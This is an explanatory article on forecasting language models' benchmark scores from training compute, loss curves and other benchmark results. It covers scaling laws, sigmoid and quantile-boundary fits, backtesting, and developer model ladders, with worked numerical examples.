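# Forecasting a new AI model's benchmark scores from training compute and from other benchmark scores

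## What is being forecast, and from what information

Forecasting a benchmark score means estimating how well a language model will do on a particular test before anyone has run that test on it. A language model is a machine-learning system trained to predict the next word of a text and then used to answer questions, write code or solve mathematics problems. Developers make these forecasts to decide whether a training run is worth its cost. Outside researchers make them to judge when AI systems will be able to do certain kinds of work or cause certain kinds of harm. Most methods use either the amount of computation that goes into training the model or its results on other tests.

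### The score and its floor

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a benchmark as a curated set of questions with answers that researchers can use to measure a model objectively. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in a family that Meta released in 2023, scores 43.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions from many school and professional subjects.

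That 43.8% is less impressive than it looks, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing scores about 25%. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning with two options per question, guessing scores about 50%. On HumanEval the model has to write a working program, so guessing scores 0%. The smallest models score almost exactly what guessing would. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists scores for 77 models, and the smallest, Pythia-70M, scores 25.3% on MMLU, 49.6% on Winogrande and 0% on HumanEval.

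The floor matters for forecasting because it hides progress. Between the smallest and the largest OPT model in the same list, training compute grows about 500-fold, but the MMLU score rises only from 26.0% to 27.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage, the same two models score 31% and 76%. A run of scores at the floor gives a forecaster very little information about when scores will start to rise.

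A benchmark score also depends on more than the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes it as the joint product of the model, the benchmark version, the prompt, the computation allowed for answering and the scoring procedure. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, using a deliberately simple scaffold (the program that lets a model run commands and edit files). It solved about 33%, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A forecast of a SWE-bench score that doesn't specify the scaffold can therefore be off by nearly thirty points, even without any uncertainty about the model.

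### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. Outsiders rarely have a direct count, so they use an approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

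Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The 6ND approximation omits some of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, since it was small for most of their models. Ruan and colleagues also leave out the data from instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, on the grounds that it is usually a small fraction of the total. Using 6ND also requires knowing N and D. In Costa's audit of a sample of 62 selected systems, all 35 models with downloadable weights have a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models have none, including every closed model from 2026.

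Training directly reduces the model's loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over many positions, measured in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%, on the correct token. Training loss is this average on the training text, and researchers also measure the average on text kept out of training.

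A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when nothing else is the bottleneck and the developer splits the compute well between model size and data, loss follows

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

with C₀ a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. That is a small return on a tenfold outlay, but a very regular one: some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and on logarithmic axes they appear as straight lines.

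Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a form in 2022 that treats model size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of the terms in the scaling law for loss. E is the loss of an ideal model, which stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

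The slope in both formulas differs from one experimental regime to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Both formulas predict only loss. Predicting a benchmark score from that loss is a further step, and much of the difficulty lies there.

### Four forecasting situations

People who say they can "predict benchmark scores" may be in quite different positions, depending on what they know about the model.

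Before paying for a large model, a developer can train several small ones with the same recipe (architecture, data and settings), fit a curve to their results and extend it. This is the easiest position to forecast from because only scale changes. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes OpenAI using a scaling law this way when deciding how to train GPT-4. Forecasts are still less reliable when the small runs use far less compute than the target model. In the experiments in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of how often a model would solve problems were useful when the fit included runs within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller runs, the error grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. The curve is also specific to the recipe, so another developer's model will have a different one.

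**An outsider who knows only the new model's compute** has to fit one curve to models from many developers, usually an S-shaped one because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Models scatter widely around any such curve, so knowing a model's exact compute can still leave its score very uncertain. In Ruan and colleagues' list, OPT-66B took about 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train and scores 27.0% on MMLU. Qwen-7B took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.4 times as much, and scores 59.8%.

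**An outsider who has the model's scores on other benchmarks** can forecast from those, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues fitted this relation on weaker models, then used GPT-4's results on standard tests such as MMLU and HumanEval to predict its score on AgentBench, a collection of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. They did not need GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

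But this method predicts one score from other scores, so GPT-4 had to exist and someone had to have tested it. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the method can't predict scores for a new model family until someone has run several benchmarks on it. It is useful for skipping an expensive test or guessing how current models will do on a new benchmark. To forecast a future model's score this way, someone must first forecast the scores used as inputs.

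An outsider who knows only a model's release date can forecast its capability by extending a past trend to that date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmark results into one capability number per model and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The date is a proxy for growing compute and better methods, so if the growth of compute slowed, the trend would probably slow too. Because this method gives the same forecast for every model released on the same day, researchers mostly use it to forecast the capability of the best model available at the time.

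Forecasters can chain these approaches. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, extrapolated a general capability score from release dates and then converted it into an expected score on a particular benchmark. This method works for models that do not exist yet, but errors from both steps affect the forecast.

### Measuring the error

The residual is the model's actual score minus its predicted score, so a positive residual means the model did better than forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts 60%, 70% and 45% for three models, and they score 66%, 66% and 47%. The residuals are +6, −4 and +2 percentage points. The mean absolute error is the average size of the residuals, ignoring their signs, which is (6 + 4 + 2)/3 = 4 percentage points. The plain average of the residuals, +1.3 percentage points, is also worth reporting because it shows whether the forecasts tend to be too low or too high.

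Many papers use squared errors, which give large misses more weight. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the three forecasts above is 4.3 points. Ruan and colleagues report the mean squared error for scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 in their paper corresponds to an RMSE of 10 points.

Pimpale and colleagues compared how well different kinds of information predict benchmark scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted on earlier releases and tested on later ones. The root-mean-square error was 6.8 points when they predicted from a summary of each model's other benchmark scores, and 8.0 when they used its Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers. It was 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date.

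The forecasts from the summary and the rating used information about the finished model's performance, so this is not a fair ranking of methods. Comparing compute with date is fairer, and there the order is less clear. Pimpale and colleagues tested both on frontier models only, meaning models that no earlier model (or, for compute, no smaller model) had beaten. Predicting scores directly, compute missed by 11.9 points and date by 12.5. When the benchmark summary was predicted first and the score was then predicted from it, date missed by 8.2 points and compute by 10.5. Few models count as frontier models, so I would not put much weight on differences of this size.

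A low error may also just mean that the target was easy to predict. On arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues found that so many models in their standard fitting set already had near-perfect scores that prediction was trivial. They cut the compute limit for the fitting set to a quarter of its usual value to make the test informative.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A close fit to the scores of past models shows that a curve can describe those models. The forecaster has usually seen the scores before choosing the curve's shape, which benchmarks to use and which models to leave out, and a flexible enough curve will fit noise in the data.

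*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy that 98% of models with a given training compute stay below, then checks how far the actual share of models below that line departs from 98%. On the models used for fitting, a step function with a separate constant for each range of compute had the smallest departure, at 1.7 percentage points, against 1.8 for an S-shaped curve. On models from the following period, the S-shaped curve did better, with a departure of 2.2 points against 2.8 for the step function. A flat line that ignored compute had a departure of 3.6 points, so the gain from using compute was modest.

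Forecasting methods therefore need out-of-sample tests, on models whose scores were not used in the fit. In a backtest, the researcher sets aside existing models for this purpose. Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their formulas on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 others. This kind of test shows when a formula fits its own data but predicts other models poorly. It cannot fully rule out that the researchers, who could look at all 77 models, chose a method that happened to suit the 30.

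In a preregistered forecast, researchers publish the formula before the test models come out. Ruan and colleagues did this in May 2024 and collected 20 newer models by 1 September. Their formula used other benchmark scores as inputs, so it couldn't predict a score for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's next generation, until someone had tested that model on those other benchmarks.

Out-of-sample tests also differ in whether they extend the formula to larger models or to later ones. Holding out the larger models tests whether the curve continues at greater scale, and all the models can be from the same year. Testing on later models checks whether the relation still holds with new data and new training methods. Zhang and colleagues chose later models within the range of compute that the earlier ones covered. For four of six benchmarks the boundary did not move from one period to the next,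 but on a set of hard mathematics problems later models rose above it. These results are good evidence about whether the relation holds over time, but they don't show whether it holds for models with ten times the compute.

A method that forecasts larger models well can still fail on later ones, and vice versa. BLOOM, from 2022, was trained with about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and scores 30.9% on MMLU. The later Yi-6B used less than a third of that compute and scores 64.1%, so even a curve that perfectly captured the effect of size among BLOOM's contemporaries would have predicted far too low a score for it. A new flagship model is usually both later and larger than any model in the fit, and the available backtests cover only short periods. Some of the test windows that Pimpale and colleagues used were just two months long.

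## Fitting a curve of accuracy against training compute

An outsider who knows only a new model's training compute usually forecasts its accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + L·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the training compute in FLOP. The formula uses its logarithm because models differ in compute by factors of thousands. The curve levels off at both ends, whereas a straight line would eventually fall below the guessing rate and rise above 100%. Kearns reports that Owen (2024) found that logistic curves predicted benchmark scores from scale most accurately and that linear functions did poorly.

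### The four parameters

The floor is the accuracy that the curve approaches for very small models, normally the guessing rate. L is the height of the climb, so the ceiling is floor + L. The curve is halfway between floor and ceiling at log₁₀ C = −a/b, where it is also steepest, with a slope of L·b/4 per tenfold increase in compute. A larger b makes the curve climb more steeply over a narrower range of compute, and changing a slides the whole curve left or right.

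With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the curve into a straight line. Suppose one model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 30% and another trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50%. Their logits are −0.847 and 0, so b = 0.847 and a = −25 × 0.847 = −21.2. At 10^26 FLOP the logit is 0.847, which corresponds to a score of 70%.

The next two tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy to 84% and 93%. Each increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, here 7/3, so the gain in percentage points shrinks as the curve nears the ceiling.

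The forecast also depends on the floor. If the same two results came from a test with four options per question, the floor would be 25%. A score of 30% would be 1/15 of the way from floor to ceiling, and 50% would be 1/3 of the way. The odds for those fractions are 1:14 and 1:2, so tenfold compute multiplies the odds by 7. Another tenfold increase gives odds of 7:2, or 7/9 of the way up, which raises the forecast for 10^26 FLOP from 70% to 83%. Both calculations assume a ceiling of 100%, which scores from the lower half of the curve can't confirm.

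According to Kearns, Owen subtracted the guessing rate from the scores before fitting the curve and added it back afterwards. Kearns used a formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. It fixes the curve's floor at the guessing rate and its ceiling at 100%, so only the position and steepness need to be estimated. He applied it to 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These have between 2 and 19 options per question, so the floors range from 50% down to about 5%.

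The exam formula describes a single question, so applying it to a whole task assumes that all the questions are equally hard. If they aren't, the task's curve is an average of curves with different midpoints, and it climbs more gradually than any of them.

Scores near the floor are hard to fit. On a four-option test, the difference between 26% and 27% is about 13 times as large on the logit scale as the difference between 60% and 61%. A model that happens to score below the 25% expected from guessing has no logit. Pythia-1B, for example, scores 24.3% on MMLU. Fitting the curve directly to the accuracies avoids these problems, but models at the floor then contribute little to the estimate of b.

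### Errors in the compute estimate

The training compute of a new model is often a guess, especially for closed models. In the example with a floor of 0, suppose the forecaster estimates the new model's compute at 10^26 FLOP but could be off by a factor of three either way. Since log₁₀ 3 is 0.477, an error that large moves the logit by 0.477 × 0.847 = 0.404. The curve gives about 61% if the true compute is a third of the estimate and about 78% if it is three times the estimate. This 17-point range comes only from uncertainty about compute and assumes that the curve is exactly right.

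The same error changes the forecast less near the ceiling. At 10^28 FLOP, a threefold error in either direction leaves the forecast between 89% and 95%.

Errors in the compute of the models used for the fit instead change the slope of the curve. If the model that scored 30% really took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the rise from 30% to 50% took 3.3 times as much compute instead of 10 times. The curve is then nearly twice as steep, and the forecast for 10^26 FLOP rises from 70% to 83%. If that model took a third of 10^24 FLOP, the forecast drops to 64%.

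If the 6ND approximation missed the same fraction of the compute in every model, including the new one, the fitted value of a would compensate and the forecast would not change. Errors that differ between models do distort the forecast, and they are likely when one developer publishes its parameter and token counts and another publishes neither.

### Pooling many model families

Within one family, where the training recipe stays much the same, compute predicts benchmark scores fairly reliably. Ruan and colleagues write the curve with a separate a and b for every family and benchmark. But open families usually come in only three to five sizes, which is very little data for estimating a curve. An outsider can get more data by pooling families and fitting a single a and b to all of them.

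Ruan and colleagues describe two earlier attempts, by Finnveden in 2020 and Owen in 2024, to extrapolate benchmark scores with linear or sigmoid curves. Owen pooled public models from different families, even though the families might differ in how efficiently they turn compute into performance.

They do differ, and by a lot. These four models from the list that Ruan and colleagues compiled all took between 2.1 and 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP:

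| Model | Compute (10^22 FLOP) | MMLU | HumanEval | XWinograd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | 2.16 | 25.6% | 11.6% | 68.2% |
| XGLM-7.5B | 2.25 | 27.8% | 0% | 69.6% |
| Phi-2 | 2.27 | 57.9% | 49.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 2.59 | 46.7% | 18.3% | 64.4% |

XWinograd tests commonsense reasoning in several languages, and HumanEval tests programming. XGLM, a multilingual model, ranks first on XWinograd and last on HumanEval. Phi-2 ranks last on XWinograd and first on HumanEval. A single efficiency factor per family could not reproduce this table, because the families differ in their relative strengths as well as their overall ability.

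Some of the scatter comes from incomplete counts of training compute. Ruan and colleagues note that the Phi models, whose training text is partly synthetic, look unusually efficient for their compute. They suggest this is probably because the count leaves out the compute other models used to write the synthetic text.

Llama 2 70B took exactly ten times the compute of Llama 2 7B and scores 26 points higher on MMLU. Qwen1.5-14B took somewhat less compute than BLOOM but scores more than 38 points higher, so the gap between these two families was larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute within Llama 2.

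Kearns measured the scatter over a much larger set by fitting the exam formula to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. He used parameter count instead of compute, so his fits ignore differences in how much text each model was trained on. For each of the 19 tasks he reports R², the share of the variation between models that the curve accounts for. R² was highest, at 0.52, on a task that asks for humorous edits of artist and film names, and lowest, at 0.12, on a logic puzzle about who is lying. Parameter count therefore left at least 48% of the variation unexplained on every task.

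Some of the variation that the curves leave unexplained is systematic. When Kearns subtracted the fitted curves, the average rank correlation between two tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. So a model that beats the size curve on one task tends to beat it on others, as one would expect if some models had better data or training than their size suggests.

He also tested the curves as forecasts by fitting them to the lowest 80% of scores on each task and predicting the highest 20%. On all 19 tasks, the curve based on size alone had a larger error than either of two methods that used the models' scores on the other tasks. This is a harsh test for a size curve, though, because many of the models with the highest scores did better than their size would suggest, and a curve through the middle of the data will tend to underpredict them.

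Ruan and colleagues split their models by compute instead and reached a similar result on two arithmetic tasks, a word-unscrambling task and a Persian question-answering task. For the held-out models, predictions from training compute were clearly worse than predictions from other benchmark scores. They were also worse for the models used in the fit, so extrapolation was not the only problem.

Pooling can also bias the slope. Newer families tend to be larger and to score higher for the same compute. A single curve fitted to old small models and new large ones attributes all of the difference in accuracy to compute, although some of it comes from better training recipes. The curve will therefore overestimate the accuracy of a larger model built with the current recipe. If recipes keep improving at the old rate as compute grows, overstating the effect of compute and ignoring future recipe improvements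 may roughly cancel, but the fit doesn't guarantee this.

### Forecasting the best attainable score

With this much scatter, a forecaster can predict the upper edge of the scores instead of the middle. Zhang and colleagues do this by drawing a line above the scores of 98% of models with a given compute, which they call a capability boundary. In a plain-language summary, they describe it as "the best performance reliably achievable at a given compute budget".

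Compute here means the compute used to pretrain the base model, the general-purpose model from which later training starts. The scores belong to post-trained models, which are base models that developers have adapted, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Hundreds of people may adapt the same base model, so many points line up vertically at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues' data from the Open LLM Leaderboard include 633 models derived from Llama 3 8B.

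An ordinary least-squares fit would run through the middle of these columns. To make the curve follow the 98th percentile, Zhang and colleagues use quantile regression, which replaces squared error with the pinball loss. Write r for a model's residual from the curve. The loss is

- 0.98 × r for a model above the curve
- 0.02 × |r| for a model below it

A model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 points of loss, and a model 10 points below adds only 0.2.

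Minimising this loss puts the curve at the 98th percentile. If 100 models have the same compute, raising the curve by a tiny amount d reduces the loss by 0.98d for each model above the curve and increases it by 0.02d for each model below. The two effects balance when 2 models are above and 98 are below, since 2 × 0.98 = 98 × 0.02.

The pinball loss has a sharp corner at r = 0, which can cause problems for the software that minimizes it. Zhang and colleagues therefore round off the corner and add a small penalty on the parameters for numerical stability. They tried a range of values for both settings and found that only a very heavy penalty made the predictions noticeably worse. They also require the ceiling to be at most 100% and b to be zero or positive, so the fitted boundary cannot fall as compute rises, regardless of the data.

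A curve fitted through the best model at each level of compute would partly track how many people had adapted each base model, because the best of 600 models will usually beat the best of 20, even if both groups come from the same distribution. A single outlier can also set the maximum. An adaptation of Llama 3.2 1B named "Benchmaxx" scores 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next-best model built on the same base scores 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues do not try to establish the cause, but they note that others usually reproduce a real improvement in method.

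A 98th percentile is much less sensitive to a case like this as long as there are many models with similar training compute. In a group of fewer than 50 models, the expected number above that percentile is less than one, so the estimate depends heavily on the few best models or on models at neighbouring levels of compute.

### Four periods and four kinds of curve

To test whether a boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues sorted the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to the models from each of the first three periods and tested it on the models from the next period. They did this for six benchmarks, which gave 18 tests.

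Besides the sigmoid, the flat line and the step function (labelled "constant" and "binned" below), they tried an I-spline. It adds up several smooth rising pieces, so it can bend in more places than a sigmoid but still never falls. Averaged over the 18 tests, the results in percentage points were:

| Boundary | Pinball loss, fitting period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, next period |
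| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| Binned | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| I-spline | 0.40 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.41 | 0.49 | 2.2 |

On pinball loss in the next period, the I-spline did slightly better than the sigmoid (0.492 against 0.493). So the evidence for the sigmoid is that, with four parameters, it did about as well as a more flexible curve. This doesn't show that the true boundary is a sigmoid, and other smooth rising curves would probably have done just as well over this range of compute.

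The calibration error is the difference between the intended share of models below the boundary, 98%, and the actual share. If the actual share is 95.8%, the error is 2.2 percentage points, and 4.2% of models exceed the boundary, about twice as many as intended. The error does not measure how far above the boundary those models' accuracy is.

Calibration error is also lopsided, because the share of models at or below the boundary can exceed its 98% target by at most 2 points. A boundary drawn at 100% accuracy for every level of compute would be useless, but all models would lie at or below it, so its calibration error would be 2.0, better than the sigmoid's 2.2. The pinball loss therefore has to be considered as well. If models average 30%, the useless boundary lies an average of 70 points above them and has a pinball loss of 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 points, nearly three times that of the sigmoid.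 A low calibration error is decent evidence that a boundary is in the right place only when the pinball loss is also low.

### Which boundaries moved

Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary held on four benchmarks, where the share of later models below the sigmoid stayed within 2 percentage points of 98% and the pinball loss was stable. The boundary shifted upward on MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark, and less strongly on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The misses were largest when the boundary was fitted to the earliest period, and they were concentrated in a few groups with medium to high compute.

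The following table gives the boundary at 10^24 FLOP, a little more than the pretraining compute of Llama 2 70B (8.4 × 10^23 FLOP).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary in later periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Moved up somewhat |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in the style of MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |
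| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Moved up |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps over a story | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | Stable |

Zhang and colleagues fitted these values to models from all periods together, so the values summarise past models, and the tests on later periods do not check them directly. This probably makes little difference for the four stable benchmarks. For MATH Level 5, the 53.9% figure combines models from before and after the boundary moved, so it is likely to be too low for a later model with the same compute.

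The two benchmarks whose boundaries shifted, IFEval and MATH Level 5, are also the ones on which post-training helps most. Zhang and colleagues compared developers' original base models with the boundary and found them already close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH Level 5. Because the boundary depends only on pretraining compute, a general improvement in post-training shifts the whole curve. The shift in mathematics came largely from reasoning training.

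The comparison also gives some support to forecasting the upper edge. Larger base models often scored lower than smaller ones from other families, but the upper edge for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. Post-training may remove some of the differences between base models, at least for the best adaptations of each.

Estimating a boundary doesn't require testing every model on the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues chose models one at a time, using parameter count as a measure of how much computation it takes to test each one. They started with models at the two extremes of training compute and, where possible, near the midpoint −a/b. At each step they added the model that most reduced the curve's uncertainty relative to its parameter count, with a bonus for ranges of training compute that had few models so far. Testing models with about 20% of the total parameters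 was enough to nearly reproduce the boundary from all the data, and 5% was enough on GPQA and MuSR.

### Models from after the leaderboard closed

After the Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models using the leaderboard's procedure and published the results as PROTEUS-2K. The models date from April 2024 to March 2026, and none was on the leaderboard. Most are popular downloads from Hugging Face, and the rest are recent releases that the researchers picked by hand from well-known laboratories.

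On five of the six benchmarks, the old boundary, fitted on leaderboard models, still lay above the best scores in the new set. The exception was again MATH Level 5, where several new models scored clearly above it. The rise was mostly among high-compute models, with little sign of a general improvement among those with less compute.

This extends the test by a year, but it is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because many of them are new adaptations of old base models. Of the 1,346 new models covered by a breakdown by base model, 143 are built on a version of Mistral 7B, the most common base. Another 171 are built on the newer base models that the breakdown names, which come from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families and have between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The finding that scores stayed below the boundary also can't show whether the boundary was far too high.

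Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to two other collections, with less consistent results. One, the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, used six older benchmarks. On several of them, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the boundary rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third period, scores on all six had stopped improving, and only MMLU still showed a clear relation between compute and the boundary. The researchers suspect that the tests had become too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. The boundary's stability on four newer benchmarks over about a year therefore does not hold for benchmarks in general.

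The other collection consists of leading models with compute estimates, many of them closed. In this collection, the boundary rose with compute on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA, but showed no relation to compute on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Few models have both a score and a compute estimate, so a lack of data may partly explain the absence of a pattern.

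### Larger models and individual models

Zhang and colleagues tested only later models whose training compute fell within the earlier period's range. The 2.2-point calibration error therefore does not measure the error of forecasts beyond that range, such as the one in the worked example, which uses models at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to predict one at 10^26.

The data also contain less information about the effect of compute than the number of models suggests. In the first period, only ten base models have ten or more adaptations each. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B together account for 299 of the 436 models built on those ten. A curve with four parameters is therefore fitted to few distinct levels of compute. A hundred more versions of Llama 3 8B would allow a precise estimate of the boundary's height at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP but add almost no information about its slope.

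The boundary also depends on who submitted models. Zhang and colleagues say the true attainable score could lie above their estimate if a rare model family or training recipe consistently scores higher at the same compute. If a new recipe spread widely, more models than expected would score above the boundary in the next period, and they would then refit the curve. This helps detect a change, but only after the models are released.

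Even a perfect boundary would not forecast a particular model's score. It would give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP about a 2% chance of exceeding 56.3% on MMLU-Pro, but it would not show whether the model is more likely to score 55% or 35%. The same regression could estimate other quantiles. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a curve for the median, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give a curve for the 10th percentile. Those curves would still describe the mix of models on the leaderboard, where most entries are adaptations of somebody else's base model. A major developer's own release is not a random draw from that mix and would probably score above the median curve.

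## How developers forecast their own next model

A developer that extrapolates from small runs of its own recipe avoids most of the scatter between model families, but still has to predict accuracy from loss. Developers commonly forecast in two steps. They fit a loss curve to the small runs to predict the large model's loss, then use an accuracy curve to convert that loss into a benchmark score.

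### The loss curve and the accuracy curve

Developers often measure the loss in these forecasts on the benchmark's own answers instead of on general text. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a task loss as the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For a HellaSwag question about a woman trying to bathe a dog, they give the model the description followed by the correct ending and record how much probability it assigns to that ending. A small model may still rank a wrong ending first while assigning more probability to the right one than an even smaller model does, so the task loss can show progress that accuracy doesn't.

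For the loss curve they use Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in parameters and training tokens, with new constants for each benchmark. The accuracy curve is a sigmoid that falls as the loss L rises:

accuracy = floor + H/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

H is the height from floor to ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness.

Fitting the loss curve takes more training runs than fitting the curve that relates loss to accuracy. Developers save many checkpoints (copies of the model partway through a run), and each one provides a pair of loss and accuracy values. Bhagia and colleagues got about 1,400 such pairs from 16 runs. But each run provides only one final loss, so they had 16 points for fitting the loss curve's five constants.

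### How an error in the loss reaches the score

An error in the loss forecast causes a larger error in the accuracy forecast where the accuracy curve is steep. Suppose a benchmark has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, with k = 10 and L₀ = 0.80, and the loss forecast is too high by 0.04.

| Actual loss | Predicted loss | Accuracy at actual loss | Forecast accuracy | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
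| 1.10 | 1.14 | 28.6% | 27.4% | 1.1 points |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 62.5% | 55.1% | 7.4 points |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 96.4% | 94.8% | 1.6 points |

If the error in the predicted loss is small, the error in the predicted accuracy is roughly the loss error times the slope of the accuracy curve. At the curve's midpoint, that slope is kH/4, or 187.5 points per unit of loss in this example.

The accuracy curve can also be wrong. The residual is then the error that curve would have made with the correct loss, plus the change in its output caused by the wrong loss. These two parts can add up or cancel, so the final forecast can be accurate even when both curves are wrong.

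### Llama 3 405B

Meta used this method for the largest model it released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes small training runs that used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta found the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget and based its forecast on those models. The 405-billion-parameter model it was forecasting took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run.

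The loss curve was a linear relation between training compute and the loss on the correct answers. For the accuracy curve, the team added the older Llama 2 models, which provided examples of higher accuracy than the small runs could reach. The largest Llama 2 model took about 84 times as much compute as the largest small run. But Meta had trained Llama 2 on different data and with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so combining the two sets of models works only if the same loss means roughly the same accuracy in both.

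The team shows the forecast for one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They report that it "only slightly underestimates" the final result but give no error in percentage points. The instruction-tuned version of the model scores 96.9% on ARC-Challenge, so the target was probably on the flat upper part of the accuracy curve, where a fairly large error in the predicted loss would have changed the score very little. The forecast succeeded across a very large gap in compute, but the same method could do much worse on a benchmark where the new model's score falls halfway up the curve.

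### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on more benchmarks and reported the forecasts that were off. Their model ladder has four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 runs. They then forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The forecasts cover these models at the end of the first stage of pretraining, not the finished models.

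Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined. One target took about 80 times as much compute as the ladder's largest run, and the other about 200 times as much.

On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social situations), the forecasts missed by at most 2.1 percentage points for either target. On the other four benchmarks, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the average miss was 6.9 points.

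The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show where the errors came from. The errors are relative, so a 10% error on a score of 60% is a miss of 6 points.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the actual loss | Error in accuracy, given the predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
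| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

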